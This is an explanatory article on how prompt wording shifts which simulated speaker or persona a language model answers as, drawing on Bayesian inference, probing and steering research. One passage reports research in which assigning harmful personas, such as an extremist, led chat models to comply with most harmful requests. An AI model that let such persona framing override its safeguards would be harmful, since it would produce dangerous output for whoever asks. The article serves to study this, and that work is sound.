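# Prompt wording and the simulated respondent: why rephrasing a question can change a language model's answer

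## What it means for a language model to answer as someone

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a document. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such networks. Their answers depend on the prompt, which is all the text the network receives before it produces its answer. Even a slight rephrasing of a question may change the answer's tone, how expert it sounds, and sometimes the opinion or fact it states. One explanation is that all sorts of people wrote the text the network was trained on, so the phrasing of a question carries some information about what sort of person is likely to be answering.

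Suppose three users ask a chat system about rent control. The first types "Does rent control help tenants?" The second writes "You are an economist" and then asks the same question. The third asks "Rent control helps tenants, doesn't it?" In this invented example, the first user gets an even-handed overview, the second a firm warning about housing supply, and the third a friendly yes. The wording may have changed who the model is answering as, which would be a change of speaker. Or the speaker may have stayed the same but replied differently because the question or the asker was different, as a human economist talks differently to a colleague than to a worried tenant. That would be a change of reply. The difference could also be a prompt artifact, a shift caused by the form of the text alone, like those that can appear when someone only relabels the options in a survey question.

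To tell these apart, we need some idea of what "who" could refer to in a language model, and that depends on how the model produces an answer.

### From documents to dialogue

Developers first train the network on an enormous collection of books, news articles, code and forum threads. The network receives the opening of a document, and training adjusts it to give more probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. A network with only this training is a base model, and nothing in the training requires it to answer questions. *Simulators* (janus, 2022) points out that a base model given a question may answer it, but may also elaborate on the question or continue whatever story the question seemed to belong to.

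Predicting a document well, however, requires some knowledge of who wrote it. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrated this with a toy encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author, who writes only what they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without author labels, and trained a small network to predict them. Of the trained network's own articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author. A linear readout of the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions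 89% of the time.

So the network had learned to distinguish the authors without seeing their names. Each article it wrote had a point of view, but the articles contradicted one another, so the network as a whole had no opinion about the toy world. Andreas draws the same conclusion about real models. If the training text comes from people with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to believe or disbelieve a given proposition, because the beliefs belong to the individual authors and characters it is modelling at the time.

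Real text is much messier than lists of propositions, and Andreas acknowledges that the models of 2022 often became incoherent, but they could do something similar. Andreas gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 a short passage in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the passage described Pat as a physicist, the model's continuation had Pat predict that both would fall at the same rate. When it described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, Pat predicted that the ball would land first, and the text explained that this was wrong. Pat's belief changed between the two versions, but nothing suggests that the narrator's knowledge of physics did. A changed answer therefore doesn't necessarily mean a change in what the model has learned.

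It takes little to turn a base model into a chatbot. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the traditional method, which is to format the text as a script between a user and an "Assistant", insert the real user's request as the user's part, and let the model write the Assistant's next line. One system from 2021 put fourteen sample conversations before the real one, all with a helpful Assistant, so that another helpful reply was the most likely continuation. The base model is still only continuing a document, in this case one where a helpful character speaks next.

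Developers now go further and change the network itself. In post-training, they use dialogues in this format to adjust the model, reinforcing accurate and thoughtful replies from the Assistant and suppressing harmful ones. They can also place instructions, called the system prompt, before a particular conversation, usually where the user cannot see them. A line such as "You are an economist" often goes there. In older chatbots that relied only on prompting, the opening description of the character served much the same purpose.

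### The same prompt, a different answer

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. At each step, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The system draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. This is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 the system always takes the most probable token, which should make the answer repeatable. However, the company Thinking Machines noted in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that commercial services can return different answers to identical requests even at that setting.

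*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) gives some idea of the size of this effect. With exact repeats of a prompt at temperature 0, about 24% of runs of OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave a distinct output, against about 9% for the small open model llama3.1-8b. Altering the prompts raised those figures to 57% and 27%. At temperature 0.7 almost every run gave a new answer, whether or not the prompt had changed. These figures count different strings of words and not different opinions, and at temperature 0 the repeated outputs mostly overlapped heavily in vocabulary. Still, they rule out the obvious experiment. Asking about rent control once in each wording and comparing the answers shows very little, because two answers to the same wording might have differed as well. What matters is whether the wording changes how often each kind of answer appears over many runs. (The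 Pat examples are less exposed to this worry, since Andreas had the model take the most probable token throughout.)

Sampling can also determine things about the speaker that the prompt left open. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, use the game of twenty questions as an example. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about the object, then gives up and asks what it was. The chatbot names something that fits all its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, because it had never chosen one. Shanahan and colleagues think the same is true of the character who is speaking, since the text so far is compatible with many characters and each new sentence narrows them down.

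Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that a few demographic traits describe many people. If a researcher supplies only those traits and runs the model twice, the two simulated survey respondents may reveal further traits that are inconsistent with each other. They do not count this as an error by the model, since the researcher has in effect drawn two different people from the same group.

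### The idea of a simulated speaker

A persona is a kind of speaker that a model can simulate, with a characteristic style, knowledge and set of opinions. The idea is much older than its current name and developed in the context of base models.

*Simulators*, published in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT, separates the simulator (the trained network) from the simulacra (the characters and scenes that appear when it runs). The simulator is compared to the laws of physics, which govern everything a student does in an exam, although a failing grade reflects only what the student knows. janus argues that a wrong answer from GPT-3 likewise reflects the character that the prompt produced, and that another prompt might produce a character who knows the answer. People kept drawing general conclusions about the model from behaviour that depended on the prompt. Andreas's paper followed a few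 months later with some experiments and the more cautious claim that models *sometimes* infer partial representations of an author's beliefs and aims, which shape the text they generate.

Shanahan and colleagues applied the idea to dialogue systems, using the more familiar term "role play". They add that an actor usually knows the part in advance, whereas a language model is more like an improviser who discovers the character as the scene goes on. They also deny that there is an authentic voice underneath, saying it is "role-play all the way down". But they explicitly focus on the base model and mostly don't address whether post-training puts something more stable in place.

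Marks, Lindsey and Olah take up that question in a paper published on the AI company Anthropic's website in February 2026. They say their idea is not original and cite all three of these earlier works. According to their persona selection model, a network training to predict text learns to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training data. They also claim that post-training refines one of these personas, the Assistant, and that users of a chat system mainly interact with it.

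On this view, the network is the author and the Assistant is a character. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose psychology we can sensibly discuss even though he does not exist. Suppose a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have made the character wrong on purpose, or may not have known the right temperature. Marks and colleagues suggest that many of the odder mistakes of chat systems, such as miscounting the letters in a word, come from the network's own limitations. So when rewording a question turns a right answer into a wrong one, the new wording may have led the network to simulate a less knowledgeable speaker, or it may have caused the network to make an error while simulating a knowledgeable one.

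In the formal version of the persona selection model, "the Assistant" covers a range of possible personas rather than one fixed individual. Prediction training gives the network a distribution over personas, including many possible versions of the Assistant (helpful, perhaps, or rude, or manipulative). Each post-training example counts as evidence, raising the weight of the versions that predicted the desired reply and lowering the weight of the rest. The result is a narrower distribution, which the text of a particular conversation continues to shift. Marks and colleagues say they are not positing a single persona that stays consistent across contexts, and they leave open how much of a chat system's behaviour the persona accounts for.

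### A new speaker, or the same one altered

The claim that wording changes who answers can be read in two ways. On the strong reading, each wording may call up a new speaker. "You are an economist" makes the model answer as an economist, and "doesn't it?" makes it answer as the sort of person who appears in conversations where people say that. On the weak reading, the Assistant stays mostly fixed and the wording changes some of its traits, making it more technical or more agreeable, for example. Both count as a change of speaker, but a change in the Assistant's traits will often be hard to distinguish from a change in its reply alone. An Assistant that has become more agreeable can produce the same sentence as one that was always that agreeable but now has something to agree with.

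The strong reading reasonably describes a base model, which is what janus had in mind. For chat models the weak reading is a better starting point, because post-training aims to keep the speaker constant. Kang and colleagues, who describe base models mathematically as mixtures of speakers, say that after post-training the speaker's personality is largely independent of the context. Their measurements also point this way. They compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on human conversations from five collections. The base models assigned real human turns about as much probability as their own output. The post-trained versions assigned very high probability to their own output and markedly less to the human turns, even though they were instructed to continue the conversation as the user. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found similar narrowness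 in fiction, where models told to avoid their earlier stories still wrote new ones that were much alike. One would expect such narrow output from a constant speaker, but it doesn't establish that there is one, since a model could in principle produce several different people who are each very predictable.

More direct evidence comes from *The Assistant Axis*, in which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) assigned roles to chat models and then asked them about themselves. Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, was given a prompt beginning "You are an economist" and asked where it came from. It replied that it was a large language model developed in China by Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, so on that question, at least, it still answered as the Assistant. Lu and colleagues report that models tended to take on roles close to the Assistant's ordinary work, such as lawyer or researcher, while still identifying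 themselves as AI.

The same paper shows why this can only be a starting point. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models to the Assistant only "loosely". They tested three chat models with prompts that assign a persona likely to go along with harmful requests, such as an extremist. The models gave harmful responses to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given the harmful question alone. A few altered traits seem unlikely to explain such a large difference, so something closer to the strong reading may well be right for prompts like these.

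Post-training affects a model's sensitivity to personas unevenly. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compared models at different stages of training and found that a model can become more responsive to personas overall while becoming less responsive to a particular attribute. How fixed the Assistant is therefore depends on the trait, and the weak reading could hold for what a chat model says it is but not for its opinions on rent control.

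## How wording shifts the odds between possible speakers

If wording is evidence about who is answering, probability theory supplies a rule for how much it should change the answer. Call the prompt x, a possible answer y and a possible speaker c. Then

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | c, x) × P(c | x)

The bar means "given", and Σ_c means "add up over all the speakers". For each speaker, take the chance that this speaker would give answer y to this prompt, multiply it by the chance that this speaker is the one answering, and add the results together. The chance that a given speaker is answering (that speaker's weight) follows from Bayes' rule:

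P(c | x) ∝ P(x | c) × P(c)

Here P(c) is the prior, the probability that the speaker is c before we consider the wording, and P(x | c) is the likelihood, the probability of wording x if the speaker is c. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we multiply the two for each possible speaker and then scale the results to sum to one.

The likelihood P(x | c) is the chance that a text in which an economist is about to answer would contain a question in these words. It isn't the chance that an economist would ask about rent control this way, because the speaker usually doesn't write the question. "Rent control helps tenants, doesn't it?" can therefore be evidence about the person replying, if questions like that appear more often in friendly chats than in interviews with economists.

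The Bayesian account of how models learn from a prompt comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). Their formula is the same as this one, but with a "concept" in place of the speaker. A concept is a hidden variable that governs a whole document, such as the usual order of name, nationality and occupation in a short biography. They wanted to explain why GPT-3, after reading "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody trained it to learn from lists of examples. They argue that predicting an ordinary document already requires inferring its concept from the earlier sentences, and that the same inference works on a list.

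They also proved a version of this. Each example multiplies the odds against a wrong concept, so that concept's weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, as long as the information each example carries about the right concept outweighs the noise from joining unrelated sentences. The proof makes strong assumptions, namely that the network fits its training data exactly, that the data comes from a simple kind of random process, and that the right concept is among those in the data. When they trained small networks on synthetic text of this kind, the networks learned from examples, and this depended on the text having hidden concepts.

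Kang and colleagues write the formula with a human speaker's state of mind as the hidden variable. The algebra still holds with this substitution, but a network might also infer a topic, a genre or a task from a prompt.

### Two speakers and one rewording

Suppose a model answers a factual question as one of two speakers. It has a prior probability of 0.9 of answering as a careful expert, who is right 95% of the time, and 0.1 of answering as someone who repeats popular misconceptions and is right 30% of the time. The probability that its answer is correct is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 88.5%.

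Suppose the question is reworded, and the new wording is 12 times as likely to come before an answer from the repeater as before one from the expert. The products become 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the expert and 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 for the repeater. Scaled to sum to one, the weights are about 0.43 and 0.57, and the chance of a correct answer falls to about 58%. It falls because the expert is now less likely to be the one answering. Both speakers' views are unchanged, and the expert is still right 95% of the time.

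The calculation is simpler with odds. The odds on the expert start at 9 to 1, and the rewording divides them by 12, leaving 3 to 4. Because evidence multiplies odds, it adds to their logarithm, the log-odds. Here the log-odds on the expert start at about 2.2, and the rewording subtracts about 2.5. Another cue would add or subtract its own amount if the cues are independent once the speaker is known, though phrases in the same sentence often aren't.

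The result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If the repeater were only twice as likely as the expert to use this wording, the model would still be right about 83% of the time. The prior matters just as much. If the expert's prior were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the original rewording would lower accuracy from about 94% to 88%, a loss of 6 points instead of 30. Since post-training concentrates the prior on the Assistant, a phrase that would make a base model simulate a different speaker may have very little effect on a chat model. On the weak reading from the previous section, c ranges over versions of the Assistant and the arithmetic stays the same.

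### Three ways for an answer to change

The formula has two places where a new wording can act, and this is enough to define the three explanations precisely.

When a change in wording changes the likely speaker, the weights P(c | x) change, and so should the answer to every question on which the speakers disagree, whatever its subject. In the example, the expert lost 0.47 of the weight, so accuracy on any question should fall by 0.47 times the gap between the two speakers on that question. It should fall by about 31 points where they differ by 65 points, and not at all where both are right. If the same phrase comes before a question about astronomy and a question about cooking, it should shift both answers, and the same change in weight should determine the size of both shifts. This is the most useful of the three predictions because the other explanations give no reason to expect it.

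Answers within a single conversation should also be consistent with each other. Suppose that after the rewording the model answers two such questions in a row, the second phrased neutrally. If one speaker answers both, the chance that both answers are right is about 44%. If the answers were unrelated, each with a 58% chance of being right, it would be about 33%.

In a change of reply, the weights on the possible speakers stay the same, and P(y | c, x) changes because the same speaker is answering a different question or a different asker. A doctor who learns that the patient is eight years old will choose other words, but won't revise any views on rent control. The shift should affect only answers that the new content or the new asker bears on. A speaker who likes to agree complicates this, because they will agree with leading questions about astronomy and cooking alike, so many unrelated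 answers will change at once. The direction of the changes distinguishes this case from a change of speaker, since an agreeable speaker moves towards whatever each question suggests, while a new speaker has different beliefs and should express them even when the next question suggests nothing.

In a prompt artifact, neither term of the formula should change. Relabelling two options from A and B to 1 and 2 leaves the question the same for every speaker and seems to give no evidence about which speaker is answering. A network that followed the formula exactly would not change its answer, so any shift is a departure from the formula. The shift should also depend on the form of the prompt. If the network tends to choose whichever option is labelled A, moving that label to the other option should move the preference too, and the answers across different subjects should not fit any recognisable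 kind of person.

The line between an artifact and a change of speaker is less clear than these definitions suggest. According to a Stanford AI Lab blog post explaining the work of Xie and colleagues, every part of a prompt is evidence about the concept, including its formatting. The post describes an experiment on 12 models and 26 datasets. Performance barely dropped when researchers replaced the correct answers in a prompt's examples with random ones, but it fell by up to 16 percentage points when they instead replaced the example questions with random sentences from elsewhere. So the general look of the examples seemed to matter more than whether they were right. By the same logic, options marked (A) to (D) may suggest that the text is an exam, and people sitting exams are a particular group of speakers.

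*The Persona Selection Model* describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It worked out in its reasoning that this was correct, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself. Marks, Lindsey and Olah attribute this to a strong bias towards "No" on yes/no questions about simple arithmetic. Their best guess at the cause is that the network may be combining an Assistant who treats such questions as tricks with one who knows arithmetic. If so, a bias that looks like an artifact comes partly from the speaker being simulated. A single answer probably can't show whether an effect is an artifact or comes from the speaker, and neither can the kind of edit made to the prompt, so the classification has to rest on the pattern across many answers.

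A deeper problem is that the formula can fit any set of answers to any prompt, because one can always invent a speaker who gives exactly those answers. The formula makes a real claim only if researchers fix the speakers beforehand. For example, a researcher could first record how the model answers a long list of questions when the prompt names the speaker outright, then check whether a subtler wording moves all of the answers partway towards the recorded ones.

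Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Demographics*, used a survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 controversial statements on a six-point scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true". An earlier analysis had sorted the statements into nine clusters. Opinions tended to go together within a cluster and to be independent between clusters. The researchers told a model to role-play one of the respondents, gave it that person's demographic details and opinion on one statement, and compared its other answers with the person's real ones. For GPT-4o mini, the average error was 1.33 points with demographic details alone, 1.16 when the added opinion came from the same cluster as the test question, and 1.35 when it came from a different cluster. The other three models showed the same pattern.

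This is roughly what a mixture of human speakers predicts. Answers should move together to the extent that they go together in people, and if belief in ghosts tells us nothing about someone's view of gun control, it shouldn't help a model guess that view. But many of the clusters also share a subject. ChatGPT's largest gain, from 2.58 to 1.26, came on supernatural beliefs, and a model could get there by giving similar answers to similar questions, with no person in mind. A better test is the cluster of polarised political issues, which arguably belong together more because of who holds the views than because of what they are about. There the gains were small: between 0.02 and 0.07 points for three of the models, and 0.13 for Llama 3.1. (The survey's demographic data included political leaning, so there may have been little left to infer.)

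### Measuring the odds in a real model

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring these odds. The study used yes/no questionnaires that describe a persona. Each item presents a statement and asks whether it is something "you would say". The five main questionnaires describe personas that a chat model doesn't normally adopt, such as a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning. Before the test question, the prompt contained up to 128 other questions, each with the answer that fits the persona. Half of these answers were "yes" and half "no", so the model could not fit the persona by always giving the same answer. The main model was the post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B.

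They also used steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) as it reads. They computed the direction from the difference between activations for answers that fit the persona and for answers that don't. Their model of the result is

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The log-odds are for the persona against everything else. N is the number of examples in the prompt, and m is the strength of the steering. The prior, b, is the log-odds with no examples or steering. The coefficient a is how much each unit of steering adds to the log-odds. γ sets the strength of the evidence from the examples, and α, between 0 and 1, makes later examples count for less. Earlier studies had found that models gain less from each further example, and the exponent 1−α allows for that. The total would grow in proportion to N if every example were a fresh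 and equally strong piece of evidence.

The equation is Bayes' rule in logarithms, with the prior and the evidence added together. Steering acts as a change of prior because it shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. Log-odds of L correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−L)), which traces an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

For example, in a made-up case without steering where b = −4, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, the log-odds are −4 + 1.5√N.

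| Examples in the prompt | Log-odds | Probability of the persona's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 2% |
| 1 | −2.5 | 8% |
| 4 | −1.0 | 27% |
| 9 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 16 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 25 | 3.5 | 97% |

Each row adds 1.5 to the evidence in the row above. This raises the probability by 6 points near the top of the table and by 35 in the middle. The persona becomes the more likely speaker just after the seventh example. The probability rises sharply between four and nine examples because the curve is steep there, so someone who tried four and then nine might wrongly conclude that the extra five were especially powerful.

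If this carries over to wording, the same phrase could change one answer but not another. The rewording that was 12 times more likely to come from one speaker than from the other adds about 2.5 to that speaker's log-odds. It would raise a probability of 27% to about 82%, but a probability of 2% to only 18%. In the second case, someone who always took the model's most probable answer would see no change.

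Bigelow and colleagues report that the equation's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the main model's actual probabilities on held-out data, averaged over the five personas. The correlation was 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.98 for both Qwen-2.5-7B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which began to match a persona after only a few examples. The equation also predicted the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than its alternative, with a correlation of 0.97 in the main model.

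These figures are impressive, but they only measure how well the curve predicts results for steering strengths left out of the fit, not for a new persona or a new wording. The researchers fitted four numbers to 725 averages for each persona and model, covering 25 quantities of examples and 29 strengths of steering. Each average covered 100 random sequences of examples, so the curve describes average behavior and could miss badly on any particular prompt. A high correlation is also not very surprising when the data climb from near 0 to near 1 and the curve has free parameters for the position and steepness of the climb.

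The experiment also can't separate a change of speaker from a change of reply. Xie and colleagues write the first term of the formula as P(y | c, x), which lets a speaker respond differently to different prompts. Bigelow and colleagues write it as P(y | c), then treat the probability of the persona's answer as equal to the probability of the persona. Without x in that term, a speaker's replies can't vary with the prompt, so the prompt can only change the weights on the speakers. This simplification is reasonable for a yes/no questionnaire, but it means the paper assumes a change of speaker, which this comparison would need to test.

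In the same paper, Bigelow and colleagues also gave the model sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" systematically swapped. This task involves an odd labelling rule but no persona, and the equation fitted almost as well, with a correlation of 0.96. The curve therefore seems to describe how a model comes to favour one hypothesis over another, and the hypothesis could be a person or a rule for filling in a questionnaire. A good fit doesn't prove that the network represents a speaker. Testing that requires looking inside the network, where researchers have found directions in the activations that correspond to personas.

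### Whether networks follow the rule

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, used a much simpler setting to test whether a model does something like inference or only copies patterns from its prompt. They gave a base version of Llama-3.1-8B long lists of nouns produced by wandering around a hidden network of links, either a grid or a ring, and the model had to predict which noun could come next. A curve of the same type fitted its accuracy, but that alone couldn't distinguish inference from copying, because a model could also do well by remembering which noun had followed which. When they transplanted activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt, the model also came to favour grid links that had never appeared in the ring prompt, which copying from that prompt can't explain. Other results pointed to copying, and they conclude that both mechanisms operate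 together.

There is also direct evidence that models break the rules of Bayesian inference. If a Bayesian forecaster extends a series of observations by sampling from its own predictions, its forecast should stay the same on average. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) reports that models meet this condition over short continuations but drift over longer ones. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to state their probabilities and found that without reasoning they generally violated Bayes' rule, while models that could reason and run code did far better. Stated probabilities differ from the implicit weights in the formula, so this second result is weaker evidence against the formula. Even so, treating the formula as more than an approximation would be unwise.

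A network could also infer the speaker, getting P(c | x) about right, and then fail to use the inference in its answer. In *BayesBench*, Jiang and Efroni (2026) tested seven models on tasks where evidence arrives over several turns. In one task, the model had to work out a user's persona and a hidden fact together. Larger models were better at inferring hidden quantities, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions.

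The departure most relevant to prompt wording may be one that Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found with coin tosses in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They gave nine models the results of 64 tosses, either as a full list or as a summary of the counts, and then added new tosses to see how firmly each model held its estimate. An ideal reasoner would treat either form as 64 observations. The models treated the list as between 20 and 53 observations, depending on the model, and the summary as between 9 and 151. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first worked out the counts in writing, they treated both forms as between 58 and 67 observations.

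The coin example may also apply to speakers, though the two cases are very different. "You are an economist" is like a summary, while a page written in an economist's voice is like a record. Both might point to the same speaker but shift the odds by very different amounts, more because of their form than the information they contain.

Ordinary prose is harder to study than questionnaires or coins because, as Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) note in *Stories in Space*, evidence in free text varies too much with the particular text to be modelled easily in a direct way. Their follow-up, on how models track the emotions in a story, replaces the either/or hypothesis with a space of several related concepts. A small experiment in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) suggests what may happen in free text. G. had Llama-3.1-70B answer a question about the night sky as a noir detective,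 a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, then measured how surprising each answer was to the same model under a plain "helpful assistant" prompt. Over the first 20 tokens, the text was two to three times as surprising under the assistant prompt as under the matching role prompt. By the 80th token, much of that gap had closed.

We would expect these numbers if the model initially gives the Assistant most of the probability and gradually shifts it towards the pirate. G. calls this reading speculative, and the model's surprise would probably also fall if it merely picked up the pirate's vocabulary. The change also took dozens of tokens of very distinctive prose, whereas a reworded question may differ from the original by two or three. None of these experiments measured how much a phrase such as "doesn't it?" raises the odds of one speaker over another, so the figure for this in the worked example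 is invented.

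## Evidence from the model's internal activity

If a network infers who is answering as it processes the prompt, some trace of that inference should appear in its activations before it produces any output. Researchers can look for this trace and alter it to see whether the answer changes.

### Probes and steering

At every token, each layer of a network has its own activations, usually several thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to give a score. To build a probe for sarcasm, for example, a researcher records the activations for many labelled texts and chooses weights that give the sarcastic ones high scores and the others low scores. One simple method is to average the activations for each group, subtract the non-sarcastic average from the sarcastic one, and use the result as the weights. These weights define a direction in the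 space of possible activations, and the score measures how far along it a text lies. The probe works if it also correctly sorts texts that weren't used to choose the weights.

A working probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Steering, which Bigelow and colleagues used in their questionnaire experiment, tests whether it does by changing the activations directly. If adding the direction to the activations makes the model more sarcastic, and subtracting it makes the model less so, then the direction has some causal influence on the output. But a large enough change in almost any direction will alter what a model writes, so careful researchers also try random directions and check that the text still makes sense.

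Probing and steering can give conflicting results. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. Probes separated the two versions' activations almost perfectly, but the direction they found did little better than guessing on paraphrases of the same questions. Steering along that direction gave no reliable evidence that it had a causal role, partly because steering strong enough to have an effect also garbled the text. A direction may therefore depend heavily on the wording of the questions used to find it, which is a problem for studies of wording.

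### A truthful speaker

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to find a speaker in a model's activations. They wanted to explain why language models can often tell true statements from false ones, although nobody labels the training text as true or false. They hypothesized that reliable sources share features such as formality and agree on many facts. A model could therefore group these sources into a truthful persona, then infer from a question whether that persona is likely to be answering.

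They tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-trained model from Stanford, with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They recorded Alpaca's activations as it read each question, let it answer, and had another model judge whether the answer was truthful. They then fitted a probe on half the questions and used it to predict whether Alpaca would answer the other half truthfully, from its activations on the question alone. The probe's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, peaked at about 65%, which was modest but above random guessing. The score was at chance on the instruction that preceded every question and rose as Alpaca read more of the question itself. The probe also beat chance within five of the six largest categories of question, so it wasn't relying only on the topic.

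The probe may have been measuring the Bayesian formula's weight on a truthful speaker, or it may have been measuring how hard the question was for Alpaca. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) fitted question-only probes on general trivia, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The resulting direction also predicted which questions a model would get right about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, but it failed on maths word problems. Unprompted answers of "I don't know" correlated strongly with the model's position on the direction, which suggests that the direction partly tracks confidence. A single speaker who knows some things and not others would produce the same pattern.

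Question-only probes may also be less informative about models that reason before answering. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that linear probes predicted success less well when a model reasoned at length, although the drop was smaller with a more flexible probe.

Joshi and colleagues' training experiment is stronger evidence for a speaker. They trained Alpaca further on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the remaining 20%, which concerned unrelated facts. For example, learning that blood type doesn't affect personality doesn't help answer whether one day's weather reflects the climate. The share of truthful answers nevertheless rose from 39% to 74%. They also tried training on false answers and, as controls, on two ordinary question-and-answer collections, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers after each kind of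 training, both on TruthfulQA and on a second test set of misconceptions from BigBench.

| Further training | TruthfulQA, judged by a model | TruthfulQA, judged by people | BigBench, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 21% | 49% |

If Alpaca stored each answer as a separate memory, correcting some of them should have had little effect on the others. If it already distinguished truthful speakers from people who repeat misconceptions, the training only had to make the truthful speaker more likely, which would make that speaker's other answers more likely too. That distinction would also explain why training on a fifth of the data worked about as well as training on four fifths. The controls make it unlikely that Alpaca simply needed practice at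 answering questions.

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer, so Alpaca could have improved by learning to contradict the question rather than by adopting different beliefs. They used the BigBench questions to check for tricks specific to TruthfulQA, and there the gain from training on true answers was only 5 points, with a margin of error of more than 10 points on each figure. The fall to 31% after training on false answers is too large to attribute to the margin of error, though a habit of going along with the question might also produce it.

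They then trained a small network from scratch on arithmetic equations, each labelled with the source that wrote it, so that they could control whether the data contained a truthful persona. Every operator had a true and a false meaning. For instance, if the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, a source might combine 3 and 2 to get 5 or 1. In one version of the data, some sources were right about nearly all the operators and others were wrong about nearly all of them. In the other version, each source was right about some operators and wrong about others, with little overlap between sources, so there was no group of truthful sources.

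The researchers trained the network on some sources with only three of the four operators, then tested its answers for those sources on the fourth. When truthful sources formed a group, the network gave the true answer for a source that had been right about the other three operators and the false answer for one that had been wrong. Without such a group, the answers showed no clear pattern. The network even gave false answers for the most reliable of these sources, because the most similar source in training was wrong about the fourth operator.

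Just before the network wrote an answer, probes could recover both the true and the false result from its activations, whichever kind of source it was imitating. They recovered the true result at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, compared with less than 50% for the result of an unrelated operation. The network seems to have computed both answers and then selected the one that suited the speaker, much as GPT-3 could have Pat be wrong about the bowling ball while the narrator got the physics right. However, identifying the source is easy in this toy world because every equation is labeled with its source, whereas a real network has to infer it from the text.

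Rewording a question can also cause errors that have little to do with the speaker the model is simulating. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured how well probes could separate true statements from false ones as the statements became less like ordinary text. They added typos to the statements, rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. The separation weakened in all four model families, even though the researchers fitted new probes to the altered text, and it weakened on TruthfulQA too. An oddly worded question may therefore get a wrong answer because the network itself represents the fact less reliably.

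### The Assistant Axis

Joshi and colleagues looked for one trait, truthfulness. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues published a much broader map of the characters that a chat model can play. With help from Claude, they drew up a list of 275 roles, such as editor, lawyer, ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each of three open chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) then answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. The researchers chose questions that different characters should answer differently, such as a question about how they view people who take credit for others' work.

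Another model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers discarded those that didn't play it at all. For each role, they averaged the activations from a middle layer over all the tokens in the remaining answers, keeping fully and partly played answers separate. Each average is a *role vector*, which represents the network's activity when it writes as that character.

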